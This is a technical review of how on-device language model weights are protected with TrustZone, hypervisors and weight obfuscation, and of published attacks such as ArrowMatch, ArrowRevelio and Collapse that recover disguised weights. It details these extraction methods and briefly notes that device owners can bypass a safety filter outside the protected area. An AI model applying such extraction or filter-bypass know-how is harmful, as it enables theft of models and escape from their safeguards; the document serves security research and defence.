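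A valuable model needs more than this, because one successful attacker can post the decrypted weights online, as users did with Gemini Nano, and others can then download them without repeating the attack. Changing the key won't protect the published copy, which is already decrypted. To stop the first attacker, the phone must also keep the weights out of its owner's reach while the model is running, so some researchers decrypt them only inside a trusted execution environment.

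## TZ-LLM: running a whole language model inside a phone's protected memory

TZ-LLM is a research system that keeps a language model's weights encrypted in a phone's storage and decrypts them only inside TrustZone, Arm's trusted execution environment (TEE). Sun and colleagues copied models out of Android apps by finding the decrypted weights in memory. TZ-LLM instead puts the decrypted weights in memory that even an attacker who controls the phone's main operating system can't read. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested the system on a development board with models of up to 8 billion weights. They worked mostly on speed, because the simplest way to run the largest of these models in TrustZone takes almost three minutes to produce the first word of an answer.

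### How TrustZone divides a phone

A processor with TrustZone runs the normal world in a non-secure state and the secure world in a secure state. The secure world has its own small operating system and a few trusted applications. Software switches between the two states with a special instruction that hands control to the secure monitor, the most privileged program on the phone.

A hardware controller enforces the division in memory. It can protect eight regions, each a contiguous range of physical addresses, and it blocks access to them from the non-secure state. It also restricts access by devices, since an accelerator or a network chip can read memory without going through the processor. A second controller determines which devices the normal world can operate. Someone with full control of Android therefore can't read a protected region or use a device to copy it.

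This works well for programs that check fingerprints or hold keys. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which presents an alternative design, puts the secure world's typical memory at 10 to 32 MB. The largest model in the TZ-LLM tests, Llama-3-8B with each weight rounded to eight bits, needs about 8 GB, or 250 times the top of that range.

Existing TEEs get their memory by reserving it whenever the phone starts, but few phones can spare 8 GB for the secure world. *FlexServe*, a later system from the same institute in Shanghai, reports that a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 GB of memory was using 8.83 GB just after starting up. When the secure world on the FlexServe test board held 8 GB, a database in the normal world handled 43% fewer transactions per second.

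The secure world could instead borrow memory when a request arrives and return it afterwards. But Linux, the core of Android, scatters data around memory in small pages, and TrustZone needs an unbroken block. Linux's contiguous memory allocator can provide one by setting aside an area that programs can use only for data that Linux is free to move. When the secure world needs the area, Linux copies the data elsewhere page by page and updates its records of where each page is. On a busy phone, Linux may have to copy gigabytes.

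TrustZone also makes it hard to use the phone's accelerator, the NPU. Ordinary apps use the NPU for jobs such as retouching photos, so manufacturers assign it to the normal world. A trusted application then has to do all its arithmetic on the CPU.

### A cold start, step by step

Wang and colleagues timed a naive version on a 512-token prompt, roughly a page of text. This version borrows memory for each request and runs Llama-3-8B on the CPU.

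| Step | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Start the software, read the model's description, set up the tokenizer | 2.31 |
| Allocate protected memory for the weights | 4.18 |
| Allocate memory for the key-value cache and activations | 0.17 |
| Read the encrypted weights from storage | 4.05 |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.89 |
| **Total before the model starts on the prompt** | **11.60** |
| Process the prompt on the CPU | 164.56 |

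Decrypting 8 GB takes less than a second, so encryption adds little to the delay. Allocating memory takes over four seconds when other programs are using the area, and much less when the phone is idle. The CPU's arithmetic accounts for 93% of the wait. Keeping the model in protected memory between requests would avoid the initial 11.6-second delay, but would again leave other apps with 8 GB less memory.

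### Loading weights in the order the model uses them

Because a language model uses its layers in a fixed order, TZ-LLM can start processing the prompt before it has loaded the whole model. While the NPU computes with the first layer's weights, the CPU can decrypt the second layer's and the storage drive can read the third's. Wang and colleagues call this pipelined restoration.

For each new batch of weights, Linux allocates a block of memory directly after the previous block and reads the encrypted weights into it while it is still unprotected. The secure world then extends its protected region over the block and decrypts the weights in place, so it doesn't need a second copy. An attacker who controls Linux could supply a false address or a forged file, so the secure world also checks that the new block adjoins the last one and uses checksums to detect altered data.

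Even perfect overlapping can't make the wait shorter than the slowest of three kinds of work:

*T ≥ max(T_storage, T_CPU, T_model)*

Here *T* is the delay before the first token, and *T_storage* is the total time spent reading from storage. *T_CPU* is the time the CPU spends on all its work, including allocation, decryption and its share of the model's arithmetic. *T_model* is the time spent on all of the model's arithmetic, on both the CPU and the NPU. Wang and colleagues found that the NPU makes prompt processing 12.5 times faster for Llama-3-8B, which would reduce the 164.56 seconds in the table to about 13. Allocating, reading and decrypting the weights takes about 9 seconds, so the phone can do much of that work during the arithmetic.

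The CPU is the hardest part to schedule because it has to handle arithmetic, memory allocation and decryption. TZ-LLM gives priority to the model's arithmetic. When none is ready, the CPU prepares the weights the model needs soonest. TZ-LLM splits allocation and decryption into small pieces so that the CPU can return to arithmetic as soon as more is ready. With a fifth of the weights already in memory and other programs using much of the remaining memory, the delay was at most 9.9% above the theoretical minimum.

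After an answer, TZ-LLM keeps some decrypted weights in protected memory if the phone has room. It keeps the early layers because the model uses them first, and later layers can load while the early ones are running. When other apps need memory, the secure world erases the last of the kept layers first and returns their memory, so the remaining region stays in one piece. TZ-LLM also saves the software's state after start-up, so it doesn't have to repeat most of the 2.31 seconds of work in the table's first row.

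TZ-LLM is a poor fit for mixture-of-experts models. These models use only some of their weights for each token, but TZ-LLM can't predict which ones, so it loads them all.

### Sharing the accelerator

A trusted application needs a driver, the software that operates a device, to use the NPU. The board's existing driver depends on many parts of Linux, and moving it into the secure world would add more than 60,000 lines of code there. A bug in any of them could expose the weights. Detaching the NPU from one driver and attaching it to another also takes 32 milliseconds, and the NPU may have to switch drivers many times during one answer.

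Wang and colleagues divided the work between two drivers. The full driver stays in Linux and manages power, clock speed and the queue of waiting tasks. A second driver in the secure world, about 1,000 lines long, sets up the model's tasks, starts them and detects when they finish.

When the model needs the NPU, the secure driver puts an empty placeholder task in the Linux queue. Linux hands over the NPU when the placeholder reaches the front. The secure driver then blocks the normal world's access to the NPU's controls, waits for any running task to finish, and lets the NPU read protected memory. This order prevents a task that an attacker started earlier from copying the weights out. An attacker could also make Linux run placeholders twice or in the wrong order, so the secure driver numbers its tasks and checks the number before starting each one.

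The 1,000-line figure covers only this driver. The operator must also trust the secure monitor, the secure world's operating system (17,000 lines, to which Wang and colleagues added 112), an encryption library, and llama.cpp, the program that runs the model.

### Results on the test board

Wang and colleagues ran four models on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a board with 16 GB of memory. The models had 1.1 to 8 billion weights and handled conversations, chat summaries and tasks in which a model operates apps. Another program filled much of the memory to imitate a busy phone.

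TZ-LLM produced its first token 76.1 to 90.9% sooner than the naive version. Most of this improvement came from the NPU, which alone reduced the delay by up to 87.2%. The naive version is therefore a weak baseline, and an unprotected version that also overlaps loading with arithmetic better shows how much protection slows the model. Compared with that version, TZ-LLM took 5.2 to 28.3% longer to produce the first token and generated the rest of the answer 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly.

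The added delay was greatest for prompts of medium length. At 128 tokens it ranged from 22.2 to 55.3%, depending on the model, compared with 10.2 to 15.2% at 512 tokens. With a long prompt, the NPU is busy long enough to hide the loading time. With a very short one, storage is the bottleneck, and decryption can happen while data is being read. With a medium-length prompt, the CPU is the bottleneck, and allocation and decryption add to its load.

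An unprotected model that is already in memory is a harder baseline to match, because it has nothing to load. Compared with this baseline, TZ-LLM added 8.1 to 21.2% to the delay for summaries and app tasks. Wang and colleagues report an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times for the conversations, which had shorter prompts. Keeping some weights in protected memory reduces this overhead. Other programs ran up to 6.7% slower while TZ-LLM was processing a prompt.

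These results suggest that a phone could run a protected model at a tolerable speed, at least for longer prompts, but a phone's storage, cooling and NPU may perform differently from the board's.

### ASGARD and FlexServe: protecting memory with a hypervisor

Moon and colleagues avoid TrustZone's memory limits by running the model in a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Their system, ASGARD, extends pKVM, an Android hypervisor that runs beneath the operating systems and controls which physical memory each can reach. The processor translates every memory address twice, first using the operating system's table and then the hypervisor's. If the hypervisor removes a page from its table for Android, Android can't reach that page. The protected pages can be anywhere in memory, so the phone doesn't have to assemble an unbroken block.

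ASGARD also brings the NPU inside the protected boundary. The hypervisor gives the virtual machine direct access to the NPU's controls and stops every other device from reading the virtual machine's memory. It resets the NPU whenever control of the NPU changes, to clear leftover data. The virtual machine runs ordinary Linux, so it can use the manufacturer's own NPU software unchanged. When the virtual machine first starts, the operator's server checks it by remote attestation and then sends it the model over an encrypted connection.

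The trusted part of pKVM is about 12,000 lines of code, and ASGARD adds a little over 2,000. The operator also has to trust the software in the virtual machine. Moon and colleagues reduced it from 28.0 MB to 17.4 MB by removing features the model doesn't use, but it still includes a Linux kernel, so there is much more code to trust than the hypervisor alone.

For MobileNetV1, a small image classifier, ASGARD added 2.01% to the time per result. It was also more than four times as fast as a simulated version of ShadowNet, which runs a disguised part of the model outside the TEE. The overhead grows when a model uses operations that the NPU can't perform. The NPU then has to interrupt the CPU to take over, and the interrupt passes through Android before it reaches the virtual machine. ASGARD groups these operations so that one interrupt can serve several. For a small text-generating model, this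 reduced the added delay from 33.9% to 3.3%.

All six models in the ASGARD tests were small. The virtual machine had 512 MB of memory, and the text generator ran a single step from a 16-token input. The results therefore don't show how ASGARD would handle an 8 GB model, where allocating memory and loading the model into it take much of the time.

FlexServe runs a model of that size in TrustZone's secure world but uses a hypervisor to protect its memory page by page. On a 16 GB board with 8 GB already in use, it allocated another 8 GB in 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for an unbroken block. For comparison, its developers also built a version similar to TZ-LLM that used pipelining, the NPU and unbroken blocks, but they didn't test TZ-LLM itself. When neither had weights in memory beforehand, FlexServe produced its first token 1.85 times as fast as this version on average. The difference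 nearly disappeared when other programs were using little memory.

Wang and colleagues had considered this method and rejected it. The second translation slows other programs whenever it is on, by an average of 2.0% in their tests and 9.8% at worst. To limit this slowdown, FlexServe turns the protection off when nobody has used the model for a while. But Wang and colleagues point out that this would expose any weights left in memory, so the system would have to erase them first and the next request would begin with a cold start.

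pKVM is the closest of these designs to wide use. Google's *Android's pKVM Becomes First Globally Certified Software* announces that pKVM has passed Level 5 of SESIP, a security certification for connected devices that includes tests of resistance to skilled, well-funded attackers. Google names on-device AI as one of pKVM's uses. But the certificate doesn't cover ASGARD's additions, and Moon and colleagues say pKVM protects against hostile software but not against someone with physical access to the hardware.

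### Where a safety filter would have to run

TZ-LLM and ASGARD protect weights but don't include a safety filter. In both, a program in the normal world can send the prompt and receive the answer. The device owner could bypass a filter in that program by calling the model directly, as Pastuszak did with an encrypted Core ML model.

The operator could instead put the filter in the protected area with the model and release only text that passes. The owner then couldn't get unfiltered answers without breaking the protection that also guards the weights. The filter would need its own memory and computing time. Like a remote user, the owner could still find wordings that the filter misses or train an imitation of the model.

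FlexServe signs each answer together with hashes of the request and the response. A remote operator could use the signature on another device to verify that the answer came from the protected model and that nobody altered it on the way.

### What a device owner could still attack

Wang and colleagues, Moon and colleagues, and the FlexServe developers all assume an attacker who controls the main operating system. None of their designs tries to stop a device owner who reads the memory chips directly. TrustZone doesn't encrypt memory, so that owner can read the decrypted weights while the model is running, and any that remain in memory afterwards.

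Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) encrypts protected memory. Wang and colleagues point to it as a future remedy, as do Moon and colleagues, who wrote that no hardware with CCA was available yet. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, reports that CCA isolates only work on the CPU, although research prototypes have extended it to accelerators.

All three designs also leave side channels unaddressed, and TZ-LLM may create two of its own. Software in the normal world can observe how much memory each group of weights takes up and how long each NPU task runs. This could reveal the model's structure but not the values of its weights. In ASGARD, Android still controls the NPU's clock, and an attacker might slow the clock to make other leaks easier to measure.

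Wang and colleagues know of no public case in which anyone stole an on-device language model's weights through a side channel. Copying gigabytes that way would be difficult, but a thief may need only the key. TZ-LLM leaves the encrypted model file in ordinary storage, where the phone's owner can copy it, and relies on the secure world to protect the key. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), another survey, reports an attack that extracted RSA encryption keys from TrustZone using Rowhammer, a technique that accesses rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. The survey describes Rowhammer as relatively easy to prevent, but it also lists attacks that monitor TrustZone's use of the processor's cache.

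A bug in the trusted code could also expose the weights. Quarkslab's *Attacking the Samsung Galaxy A Boot Chain* describes how researchers combined several flaws in a mid-range Samsung phone's boot software and secure monitor to read anything in the secure world's memory, including stored keys. On a phone running TZ-LLM, the same access would reveal the decrypted weights.

Putting a language model in the secure world also puts the phone's owner at risk. *Aster* (2024), a proposal for redesigning Android's TEE, describes trusted applications that accept a memory address from an ordinary app without checking whether the app is allowed to use it. The secure world can read and write all of the normal world's memory, so a malicious app can use such a bug to reach the Android kernel. A program as large as llama.cpp gives attackers more code to search for bugs. Wang and colleagues isolate it from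 other trusted applications, which should protect fingerprints and payment keys as long as the secure operating system has no serious flaws. App developers can't expose owners to this risk without the manufacturer's help, at least in FlexServe, where the manufacturer has to sign the trusted application.

A flaw can also come from code that runs before the TEE's own software. In 2026, Android Authority reported that researchers at Ledger, a cryptocurrency wallet maker, had connected a CMF Phone 1 to a laptop and broken its protection in 45 seconds, without starting Android. They recovered the PIN and decrypted the phone's storage. Ledger suggested that the fault was in the secure operating system, made by Trustonic, but Trustonic told Android Authority that the same version had no such problem on other manufacturers' chips.

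The official description supports Trustonic's account. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-20435* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, places the error in the preloader, one of the first programs to run when the phone starts. It rates the flaw as medium, with a score of 4.6 out of 10. The scoring system gives lower scores to flaws that require physical access, since most attackers don't have the victim's phone. That offers little reassurance to an operator trying to keep weights from the phone's owner, who already has physical access.

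## ArrowCloak and related schemes: disguising weights handed to an untrusted GPU

TZ-LLM and ASGARD let a device's accelerator work inside the protected area. On many laptops and local servers an operator can't do that, because the processor's TEE doesn't cover the GPU, and few GPUs have a TEE of their own. Running the whole model on the processor is slow. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, needed 23.3 seconds to run one input through GPT2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, inside Intel's SGX TEE. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who built TZ-LLM.)

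The same job took 6.4 seconds with ArrowCloak, their own design. The TEE gives the GPU a disguised version of the weights, the GPU does the heavy arithmetic, and the TEE corrects the result. Researchers call this weight obfuscation. It appeals to operators because it works on GPUs that people already own. But in August 2026 another team published an attack that rebuilds a working copy of a small language model from ArrowCloak's disguised weights in less than 12 seconds.

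### What the TEE keeps and what it hands over

In each layer, the model multiplies a table of activations, *X*, by a table of weights, *W*. If the prompt has *l* tokens and *W* is *n* by *n*, this takes about *l × n²* multiplications. Wang and colleagues estimate that these multiplications make up about 66% of a language model's computation, comparing tokens with each other makes up another 25%, and everything else makes up less than 8%. The GPU can do the first two quickly, so the TEE does the rest and stores the secrets it needs to undo the disguise.

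The division of labour comes from *Slalom* (2018), in which Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh protected a customer's data on somebody else's server. As the survey *From Models to Services* (2026) describes the method, the TEE adds random numbers, *R*, to the input and sends *X + R* to the GPU. The GPU returns *XW + RW*, and the TEE subtracts *RW*, which it calculated in advance. It then checks the GPU's work with Freivalds' algorithm, which multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of numbers and compares the results. This takes much less computation than repeating the multiplication. Slalom processed 4 to 11 times as many inputs per second as a model running wholly in SGX. The GPU still held the weights in readable form, because Tramèr and Boneh were protecting the customer's data and not the model.

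An operator could mask the weights in the same way by giving the GPU *W + R*. For a user's input *X*, the GPU would return *XW + XR*. If every entry of *R* is random, the GPU's owner learns almost nothing about *W*. But the TEE has to subtract *XR*, which takes as many multiplications to calculate as *XW*. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* calls this kind of mask self-defeating. Slalom avoids the problem because its TEE knows both the random numbers and the weights beforehand, so it can calculate what to subtract in advance. Here the TEE can't do that because it doesn't know *X* beforehand. Storing *R* would also take as much protected memory as storing the weights.

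Practical schemes therefore use masks with a simple structure, which the TEE can remove in roughly *l × n* steps. For *n* = 768, the width of several models in these tests, that is 768 times less work. The TEE also masks the activations it sends out, much as Slalom does. Otherwise an attacker could record a layer's true inputs and outputs and use linear algebra to work out its weights.

### Shuffled and rescaled columns

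Each column of *W* produces one number per token. If the TEE shuffles the columns before sending them to the GPU, the results come back in the wrong order, and the TEE restores the order. If the TEE multiplies a column by 3, it then divides that column's results by 3.

Wang and colleagues reviewed eight earlier schemes and found that seven relied mainly on these two operations. TransLinkGuard shuffles each layer's columns differently, while CoreGuard uses a single shuffle for every layer. SOTER multiplies weights by a secret number that it changes from time to time. ShadowNet scales and shuffles the columns and adds a mask, but the GPU calculates the mask's contribution, which reveals part of the mask. TSQP retrains the model to look less like the public model it came from, then scales it. GroupCover, the exception, mixes whole groups of columns together. Undoing that requires a matrix multiplication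 inside the TEE, which takes far more computation than undoing the other schemes' changes.

Developers of several of these schemes had tested them by training a copy that started from the disguised weights. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 categories. By this test, starting from TransLinkGuard's disguised weights was worse for an attacker than having none of the private weights. A copy that started from the disguised weights got 5.4% of the photos right, while an attacker who never saw any of the private weights, and had only a few of the model's answers to learn from, got 44.1%.

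### ArrowMatch: comparing directions

A column of weights can be pictured as an arrow in a high-dimensional space. Scaling a column changes the arrow's length and shuffling the columns changes their order, but neither changes the arrow's direction. ArrowMatch, the attack in *Game of Arrows*, uses this direction to identify each column.

The attacker needs something to compare the arrows with, and a public model can often provide it. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so many companies download a public model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Fine-tuning barely changes the arrows' directions. Wang and colleagues measured the change by cosine distance, which is 0 for two arrows in the same direction and 1 for two at right angles. On average, a private column was 0.0006 from the public column it started as, 0.80 from the next closest public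 column, and 0.995 from a random one.

ArrowMatch reverses the shuffle by pairing each disguised column with the closest public column. It then rescales each column to the length of its public counterpart and briefly trains the resulting model on data labelled by the protected model, using less than 1% as much data as the original training set.

In the tests on base-size models, ArrowMatch put at least 99.98% of the columns in the right place. On CIFAR-100, the copy it took from TransLinkGuard scored 89.9%, compared with 92.8% for an attacker who had the unprotected weights. Across all models, tasks and schemes, ArrowMatch's copies were 1.67 times as accurate as those made without access to any private weights, while copies made with complete access were 1.70 times as accurate. Wang and colleagues didn't test CoreGuard separately because it disguises weights in the same way as TransLinkGuard.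 TSQP's retraining lowered the attacker's score on CIFAR-100 only to 86.8%, and it can't move the model much further from the public one without making the model less accurate.

### ArrowCloak's shared mask

ArrowCloak changes the directions too. For each layer, the operator adds up the private columns, *w₁* to *wₙ*, in secret proportions to make one mask column:

*v = k₁w₁ + k₂w₂ + … + kₙwₙ*

Each disguised column is then a mixture of the original and the mask, with its own secret numbers *pᵢ* and *qᵢ*:

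*w̄ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv*

Finally the operator shuffles the columns. When the GPU returns its results, the TEE reverses the shuffle, which gives a result *ȳᵢ* for each disguised column, and recovers the true result:

*yᵢ = (ȳᵢ − qᵢXv) / pᵢ*

The TEE calculates *Xv* only once per layer, and this takes just *l × n* multiplications because *v* is a single column.

Suppose a layer has three private columns, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), and every *k* is 1, so the mask is (1,1,1). With *p* = 2 and *q* = 10, the first column becomes (12,10,10). With *p* = 1 and *q* = 20, the second becomes (20,21,20). With *p* = 1 and *q* = 5, the third becomes (5,5,6). If the input is (2,5,1), the GPU multiplies its entries by the matching entries of the first disguised column and adds them up to get 24 + 50 + 10 = 84. The TEE multiplies the input by the mask in the same way to get 8, subtracts 10 × 8 from 84, and divides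 by 2 to get 2, which is the correct product of the input and the private column (1,0,0).

The disguised columns now point in nearly the same direction. The cosine (1 minus the cosine distance) of (12,10,10) is 0.65 with its own original and 0.54 with each of the others. For (20,21,20), it is 0.60 and 0.57. These gaps are still large enough to match the columns in this simple example. In a real layer, the mask is closer to some public columns than to others, and these differences can easily outweigh a small gap.

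ArrowCloak worked well against ArrowMatch. On CIFAR-100 the attacker's copy scored 55.2%, and on average the copies were only 1.10 times as accurate as those made without any private weights. Correcting the results in the TEE took 41% of the running time, but ArrowCloak was still 2.83 times as fast as running everything in SGX. The evaluation's weak point is that ArrowMatch was designed for the older schemes, while an attacker who knows how ArrowCloak works would look for the mask.

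### ArrowRevelio: removing the mask

Every column in a layer has a different amount of mask in it, but the mask always points in the same direction. ArrowRevelio, an attack described in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), finds that direction and ignores it when comparing columns.

In the example, the attacker has the three disguised columns in an unknown order and a public model with the columns (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). To remove the direction (1,1,1) from a column, the attacker subtracts the average of its entries from each entry. The disguised column (12,10,10) has an average of 10⅔, so it becomes (1⅓, −⅔, −⅔). The public column (1,0,0) becomes (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). The disguised result is twice the public one, so their cosine is 1. The public columns (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) become (−⅓, ⅔, −⅓) and (−⅓, −⅓, ⅔), and each has a cosine of −0.5 with the disguised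 column. Each disguised column has a cosine of 1 with its own counterpart and −0.5 with the other two, so the attacker can undo the shuffle.

A real attacker first has to estimate the mask's direction. The disguised columns are spread out along that direction because the values of *q* differ. Liu and colleagues subtract the average column from each column and apply singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the directions in which columns vary most. The first direction it gives is very close to the mask's.

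They also derived a limit on the error. If *λ* is the strength of the mask's pattern, *δ* is the strength of everything else, and *θ* is the angle between the estimated direction and the true one, then:

*sin²θ ≤ 2δ/λ*

The mask is a sum of many columns and appears in all of them. Under conditions that Liu and colleagues set out, *λ* therefore grows at least as fast as *n²*, and *δ/λ* shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*. Wider layers should be easier to attack, so making a model larger shouldn't make it safer. In the three classifiers they measured, *δ/λ* was below 0.0006 in every layer, and the estimated direction was off by at most 0.032 degrees.

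After removing the mask direction from both sets of columns, ArrowRevelio finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. It then estimates how much scaling and how much mask each disguised column contains, subtracts the mask from that column and divides by the scale. It uses the public column only as a guide, so the result keeps the operator's fine-tuning changes. The attacker doesn't need to query the protected model or have any training data.

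Liu and colleagues ran the attack on six combinations of model and task, using ArrowCloak's published code to disguise the weights. It matched between 99.92 and 100% of the columns correctly. For the three classifiers, they compared the copy's accuracy with the original's and counted how often the two gave the same answer:

| Model and task | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
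| ViT-B/16, photos in 100 categories | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, positive or negative film reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, positive or negative film reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

A fourth model, which outlines polyps in medical images, matched its copy on 98.35% of its output. The evidence for the two image generators is weaker. The copies of the emoji generator produced the same subjects as the original, but with different accessories, backgrounds and outlines. Liu and colleagues suggest that small errors in the weights build up over the many steps these models take to produce a picture.

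A copy made with ArrowRevelio runs entirely on the owner's GPU, so even a safety filter inside the TEE would never see its answers.

### The borrowed hardness argument

Wang and colleagues had also offered a mathematical reason to trust ArrowCloak. They argued that recovering the weights amounts to solving Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem that cryptographers believe is hard and use as the basis for many encryption methods. In LWE, someone picks a secret list of numbers *s*, publishes a random table *A*, and also publishes:

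*b = As + e* (mod *q*)

Here *e* is a list of small random errors, and "mod *q*" means keeping only the remainder after division by *q*. Without the errors, anyone could find *s* by solving simultaneous equations, but adding them leaves no known efficient method when the parameters are suitably chosen.

ArrowCloak's weights satisfy an equation that looks similar. The public weights equal the disguised weights times a secret table, plus the difference between the public and private weights. Wang and colleagues treated that difference as the error.

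Liu and colleagues found that the argument is backwards. To show that ArrowCloak is at least as hard to break as LWE is to solve, Wang and colleagues would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. They showed only that an ArrowCloak problem can be written in the notation of LWE, and easy problems can be written that way too. Similarly, 1,000,000 is easy to factor even though factoring large numbers is hard in general.

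The equation also stops holding when Wang and colleagues convert ArrowCloak's weights to whole numbers, as LWE requires. They multiply each table by a large number, *Δ*, and round, so the product of two tables contains *Δ²* while the rest of the equation contains only *Δ*. Keeping remainders doesn't fix the mismatch, which matters because a version of LWE without the remainders is often easy to solve.

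In real LWE, *A* is completely random and the errors are independent of it. In ArrowCloak, both depend on the private weights. Wang and colleagues had checked only whether the differences between the public and private weights followed a wide enough bell curve, as suitable random errors would. When Liu and colleagues repeated the check, all 73 protected layers of BERT-base passed, but only 1 of 48 did in the photo classifier and none of the 128 in either image generator. Passing didn't protect BERT-base, where ArrowRevelio matched every column. It also matched 99.9% of the columns in a model that Liu and colleagues deliberately built with bell-curve differences.

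Chiang and colleagues had noticed a flaw in the LWE argument a few weeks earlier, in a paper on their own scheme, MOSAIC. They pointed out that replacing ArrowCloak's fine-tuning differences with fresh random noise measurably changes the output. This undermines the proof but doesn't give an attacker the weights.

### More mask directions

The natural fix is to use several mask directions and mix them differently in each column. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, whose columns have 768 entries. They also counted the arithmetic the TEE needs to remove the masks, as a share of the arithmetic it would need to run all the protected layers itself.

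| Mask directions | Columns matched | Copy gives same answer as original | TEE arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker can still count the mask directions, because the strength of the patterns drops sharply after the last one, and can still match the columns, because even 512 masks leave 256 dimensions untouched. But the attack can't separate the masks from the part of each private column that lies along the mask directions. With 512 directions, the copy agrees with the original about half the time, which is chance level for a task with two possible answers.

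By then the TEE is doing as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU, which is the same problem as with the fully random mask. An intermediate setting may suit an operator who is content to degrade the copy a little, but at 256 directions the TEE does half of the original work and the copy still gives the same answer three times out of four. These are counts of operations, so actual times would depend on the hardware.

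### Collapse: one attack on the whole family

In September 2026, *Understanding the Security Boundary* showed that ArrowCloak's weakness was common to many other schemes. Its authors reduced the disguises in seven schemes to four operations: shuffling columns, scaling columns, changing a small number of individual weights, and adding a mask with only a few directions. However a designer combines these, the result can be written as:

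*(W + S + L) D Π*

*S* is a table that is almost all zeros, *L* is the mask with few directions, *D* scales the columns and *Π* shuffles them. The Collapse attack targets this one formula and therefore covers every efficient combination of the four operations.

Collapse compares different disguised versions of the same weights. Many schemes, including ArrowCloak, let the operator change the secret numbers regularly so that an attacker can't collect much information about any one disguise, but each change gives the device's owner another version to compare.

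The attacker compares the versions by counting independent directions. Suppose the mask has two directions, and the attacker takes 32 columns from one version and 32 from another. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, together they contain 36 directions: 32 from the weights and two from each mask. Each column that the sets don't share adds one to the count. The attacker swaps columns until the count falls to 36, then works out which column corresponds to which. With four versions aligned this way, the attack can calculate the masks and subtract them. Like ArrowMatch, it finishes by matching columns to the public model and training briefly on a small amount of labelled data. For the few weights that *S* changed, it starts from the public values.

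Collapse was tested on ten combinations of model and task, with models of up to 1.5 billion weights. Against ArrowCloak, the copies had an average accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 91.1% for an attacker with the unprotected weights and 62.5% for one who fine-tuned the public model on the same small amount of data. Collapse did just as well against LoRO, which hides the weights behind a low-rank mask. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) had reported that the scheme made inference take 1.49 times as long, compared with 112 times for running the whole model in a TEE.

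The paper concludes that changing the secret numbers more often can make these schemes weaker. Changing them less often wouldn't help ArrowCloak either, because ArrowRevelio needs only one version.

### Newer designs and how far they have been tested

The same paper proposes two more operations. The first mixes private columns in pairs, so that the GPU receives, for example, *w₁ + βw₂* in place of *w₁*. No disguised column then points in the same direction as a single private column. The second mixes the rows as well, and the TEE compensates by mixing the activations in the opposite way. Both take little computation to undo because each number is mixed with only one other. Running one block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds with the extended scheme and 923 with ArrowCloak.

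Against this scheme, Collapse's copies averaged 62.2%, about what the attacker could get by fine-tuning the public model alone. For one small language model judging film reviews, however, the copy scored 66.9% and the fine-tuned public model 51.2%, so the disguised weights may still have revealed some information. More importantly, the paper tested Collapse unchanged. An attacker who knew about the new operations could look for pairs of public columns that combine to give each disguised one, although the row mixing would make this harder. The paper leaves such attacks to future work and doesn't claim that the scheme is secure in general. ArrowCloak's security was similarly uncertain when it had been tested only against ArrowMatch.

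*SLIM*, presented by Wang, Guan and colleagues at the machine learning conference ICML, also mixes columns, using a method called T-Way Mixing. This method repeatedly combines columns in small blocks, using mathematical reflections that are easy to reverse, and shuffles the columns between rounds. SLIM also lets disguised activations pass through several layers before they return to the TEE. Because each return takes time, this makes SLIM up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier obfuscation schemes. *SLIM* claims robust security, but its abstract doesn't name any attack that the developers tried, and the paper came out before ArrowRevelio and Collapse. The mixing should stop an attacker from simply matching columns one by one, but it is unknown whether SLIM would withstand an attack designed for it.

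MOSAIC goes back to cryptography. According to a short notice from the cryptography company zkSecurity, it masks the multiplications using a method that relies on LWE and a related problem, and it can handle models with about 70 billion weights. If the proof is sound, breaking the mask would mean solving a problem that cryptographers have studied for years, which is a much better reason to trust the scheme than its resistance to a few attacks. The notice also says that the model's accuracy stays close to normal. In a comment below the notice, a reader objects that the evidence is a single programming benchmark, where a large model can tolerate small errors, and that the errors might build up in long answers.

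*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) aims to protect fine-tuned models without disguising their weights. Anyone can download the public base model, so the operator needs to hide only what fine-tuning added. If the operator fine-tunes with LoRA adapters, the small add-ons that Chrome also uses, those additions are separate from the base model and may fit in the TEE. Keeping all of them there slows inference, because data has to move between the TEE and the GPU in every layer. AegisGuard therefore measures which adapters would help a thief most, keeps those in the TEE and gives the GPU the rest in readable form. Column matching is irrelevant to this design, whose security depends on whether the measurements correctly predict what a thief could do with the exposed adapters.

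*MirageNet* (2026) also splits the work for image models built from convolutions, which slide small grids of weights across a picture. The GPU processes shared fragments and damaged versions of the weights, and the TEE holds the coefficients for combining the results.

### Without a public model to compare

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse all assume that the operator fine-tuned a public model and that the attacker can identify it. Identifying the model is usually easy. Liu and colleagues score each candidate by how clearly its columns match the disguised ones. The GPT-2 model that the operator had fine-tuned scored 0.805, while another GPT-2 model with the same structure, trained separately from scratch, scored 0.009.

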